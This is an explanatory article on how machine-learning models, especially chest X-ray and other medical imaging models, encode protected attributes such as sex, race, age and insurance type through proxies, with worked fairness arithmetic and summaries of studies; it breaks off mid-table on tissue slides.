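# Encoded demographic bias: how models learn patterns of race, sex, age and income they were never trained to find

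## What does it mean for a model to encode an attribute it was never given?

Machine-learning models often encode a person's sex, race, age or income even though nobody supplied that information or trained them to predict it. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, trained a neural network only to detect 14 conditions in chest X-rays. A simple classifier could then tell women from men using the numbers the network computes in making a diagnosis, with a score above 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

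A model of this kind learns from examples that each pair an input with a label, the answer the developers want, such as "fluid around the lungs" or "no fluid". The pieces of information in the input are called features. In an image these are pixels; in a health record they might be blood pressure, home address and the number of past visits. Training adjusts the model's internal weights to bring its outputs closer to the labels. In a deep neural network, most of the layers turn the input into a list of numbers, called the embedding, and only the last layer turns that list into a prediction, by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results. The chest X-ray network's embedding has 1,024 entries, none of them named, so nobody can look up "sex" among them. What an embedding encodes matters most for foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data, because other developers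 reuse their embeddings for many tasks and bring whatever information the embeddings contain into each one.

To test whether a model's embedding encodes sex, researchers freeze the network, remove its last layer, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict sex from the embedding. They usually evaluate the probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen woman a higher score for "female" than a randomly chosen man. If the AUROC is above 0.5 on patients the probe has not seen before, the model encodes sex.

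A high probe score for sex or race does not prove that the disease model learned to detect either. Glocker and colleagues ran the same test on a network trained only on everyday photographs, and the probe again scored above 0.90 for sex. Even on a network with random weights, a probe recognized race better than chance, scoring 0.67 to 0.75 depending on the group. X-rays contain information about sex and race, and many ways of turning an X-ray into numbers preserve it.

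Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that the result also depends on who is in the test data. For example, an embedding might have a single entry, which is 1 if the patient shows signs of a disease and 0 if not. If the disease affects 30% of one group and 10% of another, a probe can guess the group from that entry with an AUROC of 0.60, although the entry describes only the disease. If the disease is equally common in both groups of test patients, the AUROC falls to 0.5. By the definition above, the same model therefore encodes the group in the first population but not in the second.

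### Leaving the attribute out

Race, sex, age and disability are protected attributes, which means that decisions should not improperly depend on them. Deleting a protected attribute from the data, an approach computer scientists call "fairness through unawareness", may not keep it out of a model's decisions, because other data can reveal it. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) gives the example of a person's name, which is not usually a protected attribute but correlates strongly with gender and ethnicity. A model that has the name can therefore recover much of the information the developers deleted.

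A model can encode an attribute it was never given when other data repeat the same information. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) call this redundant encoding in *Fairness Through Awareness*, and later work keeps returning to their early explanation. They had in mind a case that The Wall Street Journal had reported the year before, in which a tracking network sorted website visitors into 66 market segments and a credit card company used the segments to decide which card to show. Such a system can give members of a minority worse offers even if nobody enters their race. Dwork and colleagues also argue that deleting the "sex" and "interested in" fields from a Facebook profile almost surely does not hide that a man is gay. They cite an informal 2009 study, nicknamed "Gaydar", which used the stated preferences of a man's male friends to predict whether he was interested in men.

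Redlining is the other main example Dwork and colleagues give. A lender denies or limits its services in certain neighborhoods, generally because the people who live there are poor or people of color, and the address stands in for race. The lender presumably knows this, but Dwork and colleagues add that a redundant encoding can have a discriminatory effect even when no one has recognized the encoding. A developer who trains a model on thousands of features is in this position. Their remedy was to require that people who are similar with respect to the task be treated similarly. This requires an agreed measure of similarity, and they concede that finding one is among the hardest parts of the proposal.

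At least part of the idea predates 2011. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) trace redundant encodings to a 2008 paper by Pedreshi and co-workers. The usual term today is "proxy", meaning a feature or combination of features that correlates with a protected attribute and can stand in for it. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Nirek Sharma (2026), who works for the lending company Upstart, names ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as proxies, and suggests that the length of a credit history could be a proxy for age. Several weak proxies can also combine into a strong one.

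According to Nirek Sharma, developers in lending still typically build their models without protected attributes. *The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), which grew out of work on a child-welfare classifier, warns of two common misconceptions: that a model is fair once the protected attribute is removed, and that it is fair if the attribute is not statistically significant. Both are wrong because the other variables can contain the same information as the attribute. Significance measures what the attribute adds after the model has taken every other variable into account, so an attribute already contained in those variables adds nothing.

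Deleting race or sex from a model's data rules out explicit rules about them, the most obvious kind of discrimination and roughly what US law means by disparate treatment. But it can also make subtler kinds harder to find. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that US creditors must ensure fairness without collecting or using an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex. A lender that has never recorded race cannot directly compare its results by race.

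### What counts as an unequal result

Where the data do exist, one can ignore the model's inputs and compare what happens to each group. The several ways of doing this give conflicting results. The invented counts below are for a screening test that flags people as probably ill.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 200 | 200 |
| Actually ill | 100 | 20 |
| Ill and flagged | 80 | 16 |
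| Healthy and flagged | 10 | 18 |
| Share of the group flagged | 45% | 17% |
| True-positive rate (share of the ill who are flagged) | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate (share of the healthy who are flagged) | 10% | 10% |
| Share of flagged people who are ill | 89% | 47% |

Demographic parity requires that groups receive positive predictions at equal rates: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1), where Ŷ is the prediction and A is the group. The rates here are 45% and 17%, so the test fails.

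Equalized odds, the criterion Hardt and colleagues proposed, requires equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates across groups: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), where Y is the true condition and y is either 0 or 1. The test meets this criterion exactly.

Calibration requires a stated risk to mean the same thing in every group. If the predicted risk is 77%, about 77% of the people given that prediction should be ill in each group. In the table, 96 of the 124 flagged people (77%) are ill. Calibration also fails here, so a doctor who reads a flag as a 77% risk will underestimate the danger for group A and badly overestimate it for group B.

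The conflict arises because prevalence, the share of each group that has the condition, is 50% in group A and 10% in group B. A flawless test would flag 100 people in one group and 20 in the other, which violates demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity for this reason, and also because a decision-maker can satisfy it by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the percentages match. The flawless test does satisfy equalized odds. But Hardt and colleagues report, from concurrent work by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, that a score calibrated within each group does not in general satisfy equalized odds. So when prevalence differs, whether a model is fair depends on which criterion is chosen.

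A disparity is any difference between groups in a model's accuracy, error rates or calibration, and it can appear in one of these measures but not another. AUROC, computed for a disease model within each group, describes only how well the model ranks ill patients above healthy ones. A model in use also needs a threshold, a score above which it calls a patient ill. If all the scores in one group are slightly higher, the ranking within that group stays the same, but more of its healthy patients score above the threshold. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in a study of 117 chest X-ray models. No model showed a statistically significant race difference in AUROC at either of two hospitals, but at one hospital the false-positive rates of 107 models differed significantly by race, by a median of 12 false alarms per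 100 X-rays without the finding.

### Encoding, reliance and disparity

A model can encode sex without using it, and can use it without treating women and men unequally, so encoding, use and unequal treatment each need their own evidence. A model relies on an attribute only if its predictions change or get worse once that information is removed.

Suppose a hospital trains a model to spot broken wrists, and its embedding holds only two numbers, the strength of the clearest line across the bone and the bone's size. Fractures are equally common in women and men, but men's bones are larger on average, so a probe can predict sex from the second number. If cracks look the same in large and small bones, bone size doesn't help the model detect them, and the last layer gives it a weight of zero. Deleting bone size from the embedding would then change no predictions, so the model encodes sex without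 relying on it.

Suppose instead that every line, whether a crack or a harmless mark, looks fainter in a small bone. A well-trained model will raise the scores of small bones to compensate, and can end up with the same error rates for both sexes. It then relies on bone size without producing a disparity. Removing bone size to make the model fairer would create one, because the model would start to miss more fractures in women.

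A real model can also score high on one of these measures and low on another. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) took all three measures on the same embeddings, using 230,697 X-rays from one hospital. Probes predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.942, yet removing sex from the embeddings lowered the accuracy of disease prediction by less than 0.001. Probes predicted heart failure less well, at 0.774, but removing it lowered accuracy by 0.018, the most of any attribute tested. Removing race lowered accuracy by 0.0015, while the gap between the best-served and worst-served of four race groups averaged 0.069. That average may overstate the disparity, because a best-minus-worst gap is partly noise when some groups are small, and the groups' average AUROCs all lay between 0.752 and 0.767. The removal was also linear,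 and a more flexible probe could still predict sex afterwards with an AUROC of 0.97, so the results cover only what a simple last layer uses.

The three are not always separate. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) applied erasure, which alters an embedding so that a given class of classifier can no longer predict a chosen attribute from it. Erasing sex, race and age together narrowed the differences between age groups in how often the model classified sick patients as healthy. Kim and colleagues had removed age along with two heart conditions and seen no narrowing, but they measured AUROC, while Askari and Golnari measured errors at a threshold, so I don't think the two results contradict each other.

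Even a model shown to rely on an attribute such as age is not necessarily biased. Ritvij Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, distinguishes two explanations for such reliance. The model may use age as a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but isn't evidence of the condition. It will then flag healthy old people. Or the disease may change the body in some of the same ways as aging. Glaucoma and aging both alter the optic disc at the back of the eye, for example, so removing the signs of age could also remove signs of glaucoma.

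### Why most of the evidence comes from health

Part of the reason is that hospitals often record race, along with age, sex and diagnoses, and several have released large archives for research. Lotfinia and colleagues used 702,206 images from ten public datasets. Lenders, by contrast, rarely observe race and usually have to estimate it, for example from surnames and addresses. Medical images also contain information about patients that doctors cannot see, as a much-cited 2022 study of race in X-rays and other scans showed. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* extends this finding by showing that disease models for chest, eye and skin images all encode age, race and sex.

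In health data, group differences are hardest to dismiss as prejudice, because some diseases really are more common at certain ages or in one sex. Other differences are harder to interpret. In one of the two X-ray archives that Glocker and colleagues used, 27% of scans from White patients were labeled as showing fluid around the lungs, compared with 16% of scans from Black patients. That gap may reflect a mix of biology, who gets scanned and how doctors describe what they see. A model that predicts these labels well will almost unavoidably encode something about race.

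A missed finding delays treatment, and a false alarm sends a healthy person for tests. Among the scans in the same archive that did show something, the model wrongly returned "no finding" for 25% of those from Black patients and 19% of those from White patients. When Glocker and colleagues resampled the test set so that the groups matched in age and in how common disease was, the rates were 21% and 20%.

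## How can a model recover an attribute that was left out of its data?

A model can recover a person's sex or race from the remaining features if they differ between groups, even if each one differs only slightly. Whether its predictions use that information depends mostly on the labels, and sometimes on how the disease being predicted changes the body.

### Many weak proxies add up

*Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, gives the example of pinterest.com, whose visitors in the United States were slightly more likely than other people to be women. A single visit barely helps a model guess someone's sex, but a browsing history contains hundreds of similar hints. Dwork and colleagues describe group membership as "embedded holographically" in such a history, meaning that the entries reveal it together but not individually.

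Hints about a person's sex add up across features. Suppose a feature follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with the same spread in women and men, but the average for women is δ standard deviations higher. Now take k such features, independent of each other within each sex. Since they are equally informative, the best way to combine them is to add them up. The women's average total is then kδ higher, but the standard deviation of the total grows only by a factor of √k, because random highs in some features cancel random lows in others. The average totals for women and men therefore differ by kδ/√k = δ√k standard deviations.

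To get the AUROC, compare a random woman's total with a random man's. Both totals vary, so the difference between them has a standard deviation √2 times that of one total. This gives

AUROC = Φ(δ√k/√2) = Φ(δ√(k/2)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If δ is 0.2, the bell curves for women and men overlap by 92%, and anyone looking at a chart of one feature would probably call the sexes the same. The second column below shows what happens as such features accumulate.

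| Number of features | AUROC if they are independent | AUROC if every pair has a correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 200 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | above 0.999 | 0.67 |

Real features are rarely independent. Someone who visits one craft website probably visits others, so the second visit adds less information than the first. If every pair of features has the same correlation ρ within each sex, the formula becomes Φ(δ√(k/(2(1+(k−1)ρ)))). This never exceeds Φ(δ/√(2ρ)), which is 0.67 in the last column, no matter how many features are added. Even a weak correlation can therefore limit how much additional features help, if all the features share it.

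Correlation between features can also help a model tell two groups apart. *How Much Data is Enough?* (Thompson, 2026) gives the general formula for normally distributed features, AUROC = Φ(Δ/√2), with Δ² = dᵀΣ⁻¹d, where d lists the differences between the two groups' averages and Σ records how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together. *Evaluating the role of correlation among markers in prediction models* (Sabroso-Lasa, Esteban and colleagues, 2026) covers the case of two features. When both are equally informative, a negative correlation between them gives the highest AUROC and a positive one the lowest. When one is much weaker than the other, a strong positive correlation can also raise the AUROC.

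Under their formula, even a feature that doesn't differ between groups can help a model tell them apart. Suppose the length of a bone in an X-ray differs between the sexes by one standard deviation, which gives an AUROC of 0.76. The measured length depends partly on how much the machine magnified the image. Magnification is the same on average for women and men, but suppose its correlation with measured length is 0.8. A model that has both features can correct the length for magnification, which raises its AUROC to 0.88. A developer who checked each feature separately for a correlation with sex would have judged magnification harmless.

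These figures assume that the model has found the best weights, which takes data. According to Thompson, a small sample allows reliable estimates of only the strongest patterns of variation, and weaker ones become usable as the sample grows. There is a possible example in *Bias in vital signs?*, where Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) predicted whether intensive-care patients were Black or White from heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen. They matched 844 patients from each group on age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. The typical heart rate was 87 in Black patients and 84 in White patients, and the typical breathing rate was 19 in both, yet their best model had an AUROC of 0.74. A logistic regression, which adds up weighted features much as the formula does, reached 0.73 with only some of the measurements and 0.61 with all of them. Extra features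 can't worsen the predictions made with the best possible weights, so the regression must have estimated its weights less well, perhaps because there were too few patients.

### Training rewards a proxy when the labels differ by group

Even if the features reveal the group, a model learns to use that information only if it helps predict the label. *Classification* describes a hypothetical company that predicts people's income from their DNA. Genes reveal ancestry, and ancestry correlates with income in the United States, so a model can beat random guessing by using ancestry without being instructed to.

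The same thing happens when the label is wrong for one group. Suppose a health service trains a linear regression to predict how much care people need. Two equally large groups, A = 0 and A = 1, need the same amount on average, but the records understate the need of group 1 by 0.5 points:

recorded need = true need − 0.5 × A.

The developers delete A but keep P, a yes-or-no feature such as living in a certain district. P matches A for 90% of the people in each group and is unrelated to true need. Among people with P = 1, 90% belong to group 1, so the average recorded need is too low by 0.45. Among people with P = 0, 10% belong to group 1, so the average recorded need is too low by 0.05. The regression gives P a weight equal to the difference, −0.4.

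That deduction applies to 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 0, which lowers their average predictions by 0.36 and 0.04. The model therefore reproduces a gap of 0.32, or 64% of the original bias, even though its data doesn't include group membership. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. When a regression leaves out a cause, the coefficients on variables that correlate with it include part of its effect.

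The 64% is the square of 0.8, the correlation between P and A. With several proxies, a linear regression reproduces a share of the bias equal to the share of the variation in group membership that the proxies explain. For the independent features in the table above, and two groups of equal size, one feature reproduces 1% of the bias, 50 reproduce a third and 200 reproduce two thirds.

A proxy also moves some of the harm to other people. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) describes reviewers who score job applicants with degrees in mathematics or statistics. The reviewers consider the degrees equally good and give each 5 points, but add a point for men and subtract one for women. Men make up 80% of the mathematicians, and women make up 80% of the statisticians. A model given only the degree will score mathematicians at 5.6 and statisticians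 at 4.4. The average gap between the sexes shrinks from 2 points to 0.72, but a man with a statistics degree drops from 6 points to 4.4.

One remedy is to include the attribute when training the regression. *Fairness-aware machine learning* (2017) gives an example in which salaries follow the rule 1000 + 100 × education − 500 × ethnicity, where ethnicity is 1 for the group that employers underpay. If that group also has less schooling, a regression without ethnicity will overstate the value of education. A regression with ethnicity recovers the true rule, and the developer can then replace the ethnicity term with the same constant for everyone. In the example of recorded need, including A would give it a weight of −0.5 and P a weight of zero, and replacing the A term with a constant would close the gap. This remedy requires a record of each person's group, at least in the training data.

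Without such a record, the weights alone don't show which feature is the proxy. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) points out that the weights also depend on how the features overlap. If two features are duplicates, ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, might give each a weight of 0.5, but it would give either one a weight of 1 if the other were missing. Lasso, a related method, might give either one a weight of zero.

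A small difference between groups in the labels can become a large one in the predictions. In another example from Ashurst and colleagues, 80% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants studied mathematics, and the rest studied statistics. Mathematicians pass a hiring test 51% of the time and statisticians 49%, so the pass rates of men and women differ by 1.2 percentage points. A model that predicts each applicant's chance of passing reproduces that gap. But if the model must answer yes or no and make as few errors as possible, it will predict that every mathematician passes and every statistician fails, which widens the gap to 60 points.

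### Pretraining can preserve the attribute without any labels

Developers train many foundation models in two stages, and the first, self-supervised pretraining, needs no labels from people. For example, developers hide part of each image and train the model to fill it in from the rest. The model can do this well only if its embedding preserves whatever explains much of the variation between images. In chest X-rays, that is likely to include sex, because body size and breast tissue affect many pixels at once.

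A simpler kind of compression shows why information about the group can survive. Principal component analysis looks for the weighted sum of the features that varies the most. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, so that larger weights can't inflate the result. Take the 200 independent features again, each with a variance of 1 within each sex and a difference of 0.2 between the sexes, and an equal number of women and men. If all the weights are equal, the sum has a variance of 1 within each sex. The averages for women and men are 2.83 apart, which adds another 2, for a total variance of 3. A sum that doesn't differ between the sexes has a variance of only 1. The equally weighted sum is therefore the best one-number summary of the data, and it separates women from men with an AUROC of 0.98, even though the analysis used no disease labels and no record of anyone's sex.

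In real images, other things vary more than sex does, such as how the patient was standing, so a single number might not capture sex. But an embedding can hold hundreds or thousands of numbers. Thompson describes biomedical data as having a few strong patterns of variation and many weaker ones. A small tumor changes few pixels, so its pattern would probably be one of the weaker ones, and a pretrained model could preserve sex or age better than it preserves the disease. This is an inference, since Thompson's theory is about detecting diseases and doesn't cover demographic attributes.

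Pretraining explains why a model encodes a demographic attribute, but whether the model relies on that attribute still depends on the labels a hospital later uses to train the last layer. If those labels are biased against women, the model can use the proxy for sex it already formed in pretraining instead of building one from scattered features.

### A disease and an attribute can change the same features

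The hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, shrinks in Alzheimer's disease and, more slowly, in healthy old age. Suppose a model for detecting Alzheimer's has learned to measure only the volume of the hippocampus, and that the average volume in healthy people over 80 is half a standard deviation below that in healthy people in their sixties. A probe can then tell these two healthy groups apart with an AUROC of Φ(0.5/√2) = 0.64, even though the model never learned to detect age. This result does not depend on how common the disease is in either age group.

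The overlap can still lead to unequal errors. If the model flags everyone whose hippocampus is more than 1.5 standard deviations smaller than the younger group's healthy average, it will wrongly flag 7% of the healthy younger people and 16% of the healthy older ones. A doctor who knew the patient's age could allow for this, but a model that isn't given the age can't unless another feature reveals it.

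Ashurst and colleagues show that the problem can arise even when the labels are fair. In their example, a model uses an early test to predict who will pass the final test of a music course. Women and men have equal aptitude and pass the final test equally often. The early test is biased because all men with high aptitude pass it, but only 90% of women with high aptitude do. Among people with low aptitude, 5% of each sex pass. A model that uses only the early result predicts, on average, a chance of passing the final test that is 4 percentage points lower for women than for men.

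Adding gender to the data closes this gap, because a failed early test is weaker evidence of low aptitude in a woman than in a man. The predicted chance for women who failed the test rises from 10% to 14%. For women who passed, it falls from 90.5% to 90.3%, and they might reasonably object. But on average the model is fairer with the attribute than without it. Distinguishing this kind of overlap from a shortcut in a real model requires separate tests.

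### How the attribute gets into the input

A causal graph shows which variables influence which others, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. In medical data, at least four kinds of path lead from a protected attribute to a model's input:

- sex → size and tissue of the body → pixels of the X-ray
- race → neighborhood → hospital → scanner → contrast of the image
- income → insurance → tests and visits → length of the health record
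- ethnicity → language spoken → wording of the doctor's notes

How a model recovers an attribute determines what could be done about the encoding. A hospital can replace a device that gives different readings for different groups, but it can't change patients' anatomy.

Velichkovska and colleagues tried to separate some of these paths. Pulse oximeters measure oxygen by shining light through the skin, and skin color affects the reading. With oximeter readings, heart rate and breathing rate, the model told Black from White patients with an AUROC of 0.72. When the researchers replaced the oximeter readings with arterial-line measurements, which don't depend on skin color, the AUROC fell to 0.60. The device seems to account for much of the signal. For blood pressure, the AUROC was about the same with an arm cuff (0.64) as with an arterial line (0.63). To look for differences in care, they used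 only how often staff had measured the vital signs, and the AUROC was 0.57. This signal is weak, but intensive-care units measure vital signs routinely, so differences in care might show more clearly in tests that doctors have to order.

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) uses causal graphs to decide which paths a model should be allowed to use. It distinguishes an attribute from its proxies, partly because it is hard to say what changing someone's race would mean, whereas the name on an application can be changed. The paper defines a proxy as a variable that the attribute influences and that people have decided should not affect the prediction. A model's predictions are free of proxy discrimination if setting the proxy to a different value, and letting the consequences follow, would not change their distribution.

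Their equations can describe a hospital that acts as a proxy. Let A be the patient's group, P the hospital and X the brightness of the scan:

P = α_P·A + N_P

X = α_X·A + β·P + N_X

The N terms are everything else that affects the hospital and the brightness, and β is how much brighter the second hospital's scanner makes an image. The model predicts R = λ_P·P + λ_X·X. Substituting the equation for X gives

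R = (λ_P + λ_X·β)·P + λ_X·(α_X·A + N_X).

If the hospital is left out of the data, λ_P is zero, but the hospital still affects the prediction through the brightness, by λ_X·β. Removing that effect requires λ_P = −λ_X·β, which gives R = λ_X·(X − β·P). If the second scanner adds 2 units of brightness, the model has to subtract 2 units from that scanner's images, so it needs each image's hospital as an input.

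The correction requires the scanner's true effect. Comparing the average brightness at the two hospitals doesn't give this effect, because the group influences both which hospital people go to and their anatomy. The correction also leaves α_X·A in the prediction, so group differences in anatomy still affect it. Kilbertus and colleagues call this the benevolent viewpoint, which allows every path except those through a proxy.

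Under the skeptical viewpoint, no path from the attribute to the prediction is acceptable unless it goes through a variable that people have agreed to accept, called a resolving variable. In a well-known case at Berkeley, women had a lower admission rate than men overall but a slightly higher one after adjusting for department, because they had applied to more competitive departments. Whether the overall gap is discrimination depends on whether one accepts the choice of department as a resolving variable. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that, in general, one can't answer such questions from data on groups, features, outcomes and predictions, because two different causal graphs can produce exactly the same data. Someone has to justify the graph on other grounds, and a wrong graph will lead to the wrong correction.

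### When leaving the attribute out is enough

In the same framework, Kilbertus and colleagues prove that leaving out a proxy, an approach called unawareness, prevents proxy discrimination if no chain of arrows leads from the proxy to any feature the model keeps. For example, if the hospital affected nothing in the image, deleting the hospital code would end the hospital's influence.

A model can encode a protected attribute even if the attribute has no causal effect on the features. Suppose people of one ethnicity live mostly in a region with polluted air. Their ethnicity doesn't damage their lungs, but a model could still infer it from the damage, because the region correlates with both. The attribute stays out of a model entirely only if the features are statistically independent of it, both individually and in combination.

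Ashurst and colleagues state a weaker condition that concerns the predictions. If the features contain everything the attribute could reveal about the label, a well-trained model that predicts probabilities will, on average, reproduce the gap between groups in the labels without adding to it. The hiring test meets this condition because gender affects the result only through the degree, but the music test doesn't because the early result means something different for women and men.

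Medical images are unlikely to meet the stricter condition, but a short list of features might. *Classification* notes that researchers sometimes choose features that are roughly independent of each other, in which case the remaining features may not reveal a deleted attribute. Even then, it warns against deleting race automatically, since the right medication sometimes depends on causes that correlate with race. *Fair Clustering* (2023) identifies another exception in algorithms that sort people into clusters without using labels. Leaving out the attribute removes its direct effect on these algorithms because there is no biased label to bring it back, but its indirect effects can remain through features such as occupation.

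Leaving out the attribute often helps somewhat in practice. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, compared models with and without protected attributes on several datasets. They found that leaving the attribute out could narrow the gap in how often each group gets a positive prediction, with almost no loss of accuracy. In one case, a model had assigned unemployed people in a European country to job training, and a version without the attribute would have been fairer and just as accurate. They explain that many different models can be about equally accurate on the same data, so a developer can often choose a fairer one with little or no loss of accuracy. But they measured fairness by demographic parity, so their results don't show whether error rates also became more equal.

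*An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) reports more mixed results from four policy problems. Leaving out the attribute reduced but did not eliminate the disparities in school crowdfunding and student outcomes, and it made the student outcomes model moderately less precise. It had no effect in housing safety. In a mental health program for jail inmates, removing race made the models slightly less fair on average.

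All of these results are consistent with the arithmetic above. Deleting the group from the records of need shrinks the gap from 0.5 to 0.32. It would shrink the gap further if the proxy were weaker, and not at all if the proxy were perfect. If a model was using the attribute to correct a biased feature, as in the music test, deleting the attribute makes the predictions less fair. This might be what happened with the jail inmates.

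## What can models read about a patient from images and body signals?

Research on this question grew quickly after Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues published *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022). They trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from the pixels of their scans alone, a task radiologists widely believed was almost impossible. The nine datasets included three archives of chest X-rays from about 209,000 patients.

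| Type of image | AUROC on new patients from the same dataset | AUROC on a different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.94–0.99 | 0.91–0.98 |
| Chest CT scan | 0.96 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Neck X-ray | 0.91–0.92 | – |
| Hand X-ray | 0.87–0.91 | – |
| Mammogram | 0.81 | – |

The chest X-ray networks distinguished Asian, Black and White patients, while the other networks distinguished only Black and White patients. A chest X-ray network trained on one hospital system's images worked almost as well on another's, so it can't have depended only on the first system's own practices.

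Gichoya and colleagues then looked for a simple explanation. Racial groups differ on average in body mass, breast density, bone density and the diseases they have, and any of these might affect an image. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, and breast density with 0.54, or 0.61 when combined with age. Disease labels reached at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and body size together reached 0.65. The network still scored about 0.94 on X-rays that showed no disease. To test bone density, the researchers clipped the brightest pixels, where bone appears. The network's AUROC stayed at about 0.95, though some bone may have remained visible. Training on data with the same mix of diseases in every group lowered the AUROC to 0.75, perhaps because matching the groups left fewer training images.

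They also degraded the images. A high-pass filter keeps only fine detail, such as edges and texture, and networks still performed well on filtered images that the team's radiologists couldn't recognize as X-rays. A low-pass filter keeps only broad areas of light and dark, and the AUROC fell substantially only when the images were very blurred. Networks reached an AUROC above 0.95 with images of 160 × 160 pixels and did better than chance even with 4 × 4 pixels. In most cases, they performed almost as well with one ninth of the image as with all of it.

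### Predicting race on purpose

These networks had race as their label, so training rewarded them for using any pixels that helped predict it. The results show that X-rays contain enough information to predict race. They don't show how much of that information a disease model would encode, because training a disease model rewards only what helps predict the disease.

Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, trained a DenseNet-121 network to detect diseases in one of the same chest X-ray archives, then froze it and trained a probe to predict race from its embedding. The probe's AUROC was 0.64, and 0.62 on X-rays from a second archive. Gichoya and colleagues had reached 0.94 with the same type of network and the same archive by training on race directly. The two studies aren't perfectly matched, because Sutariya and Petersen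 used one X-ray per patient and sampled equal numbers of each disease from four racial and ethnic groups. But the difference is large, and 0.64 is no higher than the score Glocker and colleagues got from a network with random weights.

Gichoya and colleagues write that models appear to use their ability to recognize race to produce different outcomes for different groups, but their experiments don't support this. The researchers didn't test whether any disease model relies on race, and they acknowledge that they established no new disparities. They also raise a sounder, practical worry that if a model made more errors for one race, a radiologist would have trouble noticing, because radiologists can't tell race from an image and often have no record of it.

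### A foundation model and three radiologists

In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied CheXzero, a foundation model that learned from chest X-rays and their accompanying reports, without separate disease labels. They chose 480 X-rays balanced by sex, age and race, and trained a probe on the frozen model. The probe's AUROC was 0.92 for predicting sex, 0.94 for identifying patients aged 18 to 40, and 0.78 for identifying Black patients. Three radiologists, each with over ten years' experience, examined the same X-rays and did fairly well on sex, much worse on age and barely better than guessing on race.

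The comparison favors the model in one respect, because the probe learned from labeled examples while the radiologists had no training in the task. The results suggest that radiologists don't learn to recognize race in images through their ordinary work, but a person might still be able to learn with training.

CheXzero detected three abnormalities about as well as the radiologists in 666 X-rays from Stanford, but its rate of missed cases differed more between groups than theirs did. In a larger archive from Boston, it wrongly returned "no finding" more often for women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40. The rates for women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 differed by about 20 percentage points. Yang and colleagues also examined 48 findings in X-rays from Spain. The rate of missed cases differed between the sexes by more than 5 points for 31 of the findings, and between the youngest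 and oldest adults by more than 20 points for 45.

Some of these gaps were measured on few patients. The largest age gap, 100 points, was for breathing tubes inserted through the neck, which appeared in only 163 images. About 5% of the images in the full Stanford archive are of Black patients, so a typical sample of 666 would include about 36, and fewer with any given disease. Yang and colleagues suggest that the encoding could explain the disparities, but finding both in the same model doesn't show that one causes the other.

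### Insurance

Images can also reveal something about a patient's finances. In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-Rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of neural network to predict a patient's type of health insurance, which in the United States is a strong proxy for income and social class. They used only normal X-rays, so the networks couldn't depend on obvious disease. The AUROC was about 0.70 in the Boston archive and 0.68 in the Stanford one. The networks could still predict insurance when trained on a single racial group. Covering parts of the image showed that the signal was spread across the upper and middle chest.

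One possible explanation is age. Medicare mostly covers people aged 65 and older, while Medicaid covers people with low incomes. In the X-rays that Lotfinia and colleagues studied, patients aged 60 or older accounted for 81% of the Medicare images, 28% of the Medicaid images and 32% of the privately insured ones. Sorting patients only by whether they were 60 or older would therefore separate Medicare from private insurance with an AUROC of about 0.75 (0.5 plus half the difference between 81% and 32%). In an earlier study, *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020), Jabbour and colleagues also predicted insurance, with an AUROC of 0.70. Their heat maps, which highlight the areas that most affect a prediction, centered on bone edges and joints, so they suspected that the network was using age.

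Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues tried predicting insurance from recorded age, race and sex, and concluded that these were unlikely to explain the signal. They suggest the networks may instead detect traces of the equipment used or the care patients received. How much age matters also depends on which types of insurance are compared, since Medicaid and privately insured patients are similar in age.

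### Tissue slides

Pathologists diagnose many diseases by examining thin slices of tissue under a microscope. Chen, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Patient Self-reported Race From Skin Histological Images with Deep Learning*, collected 5,266 skin slides from 2,471 patients of the Mount Sinai health system in New York. Skin color isn't readily apparent in such slides. A pathology foundation model turned small tiles of each slide into embeddings, and a second model combined the embeddings to predict race. The researchers tested four foundation models on each of three versions of the data. The table gives the average AUROC.

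| Slides used | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | All groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
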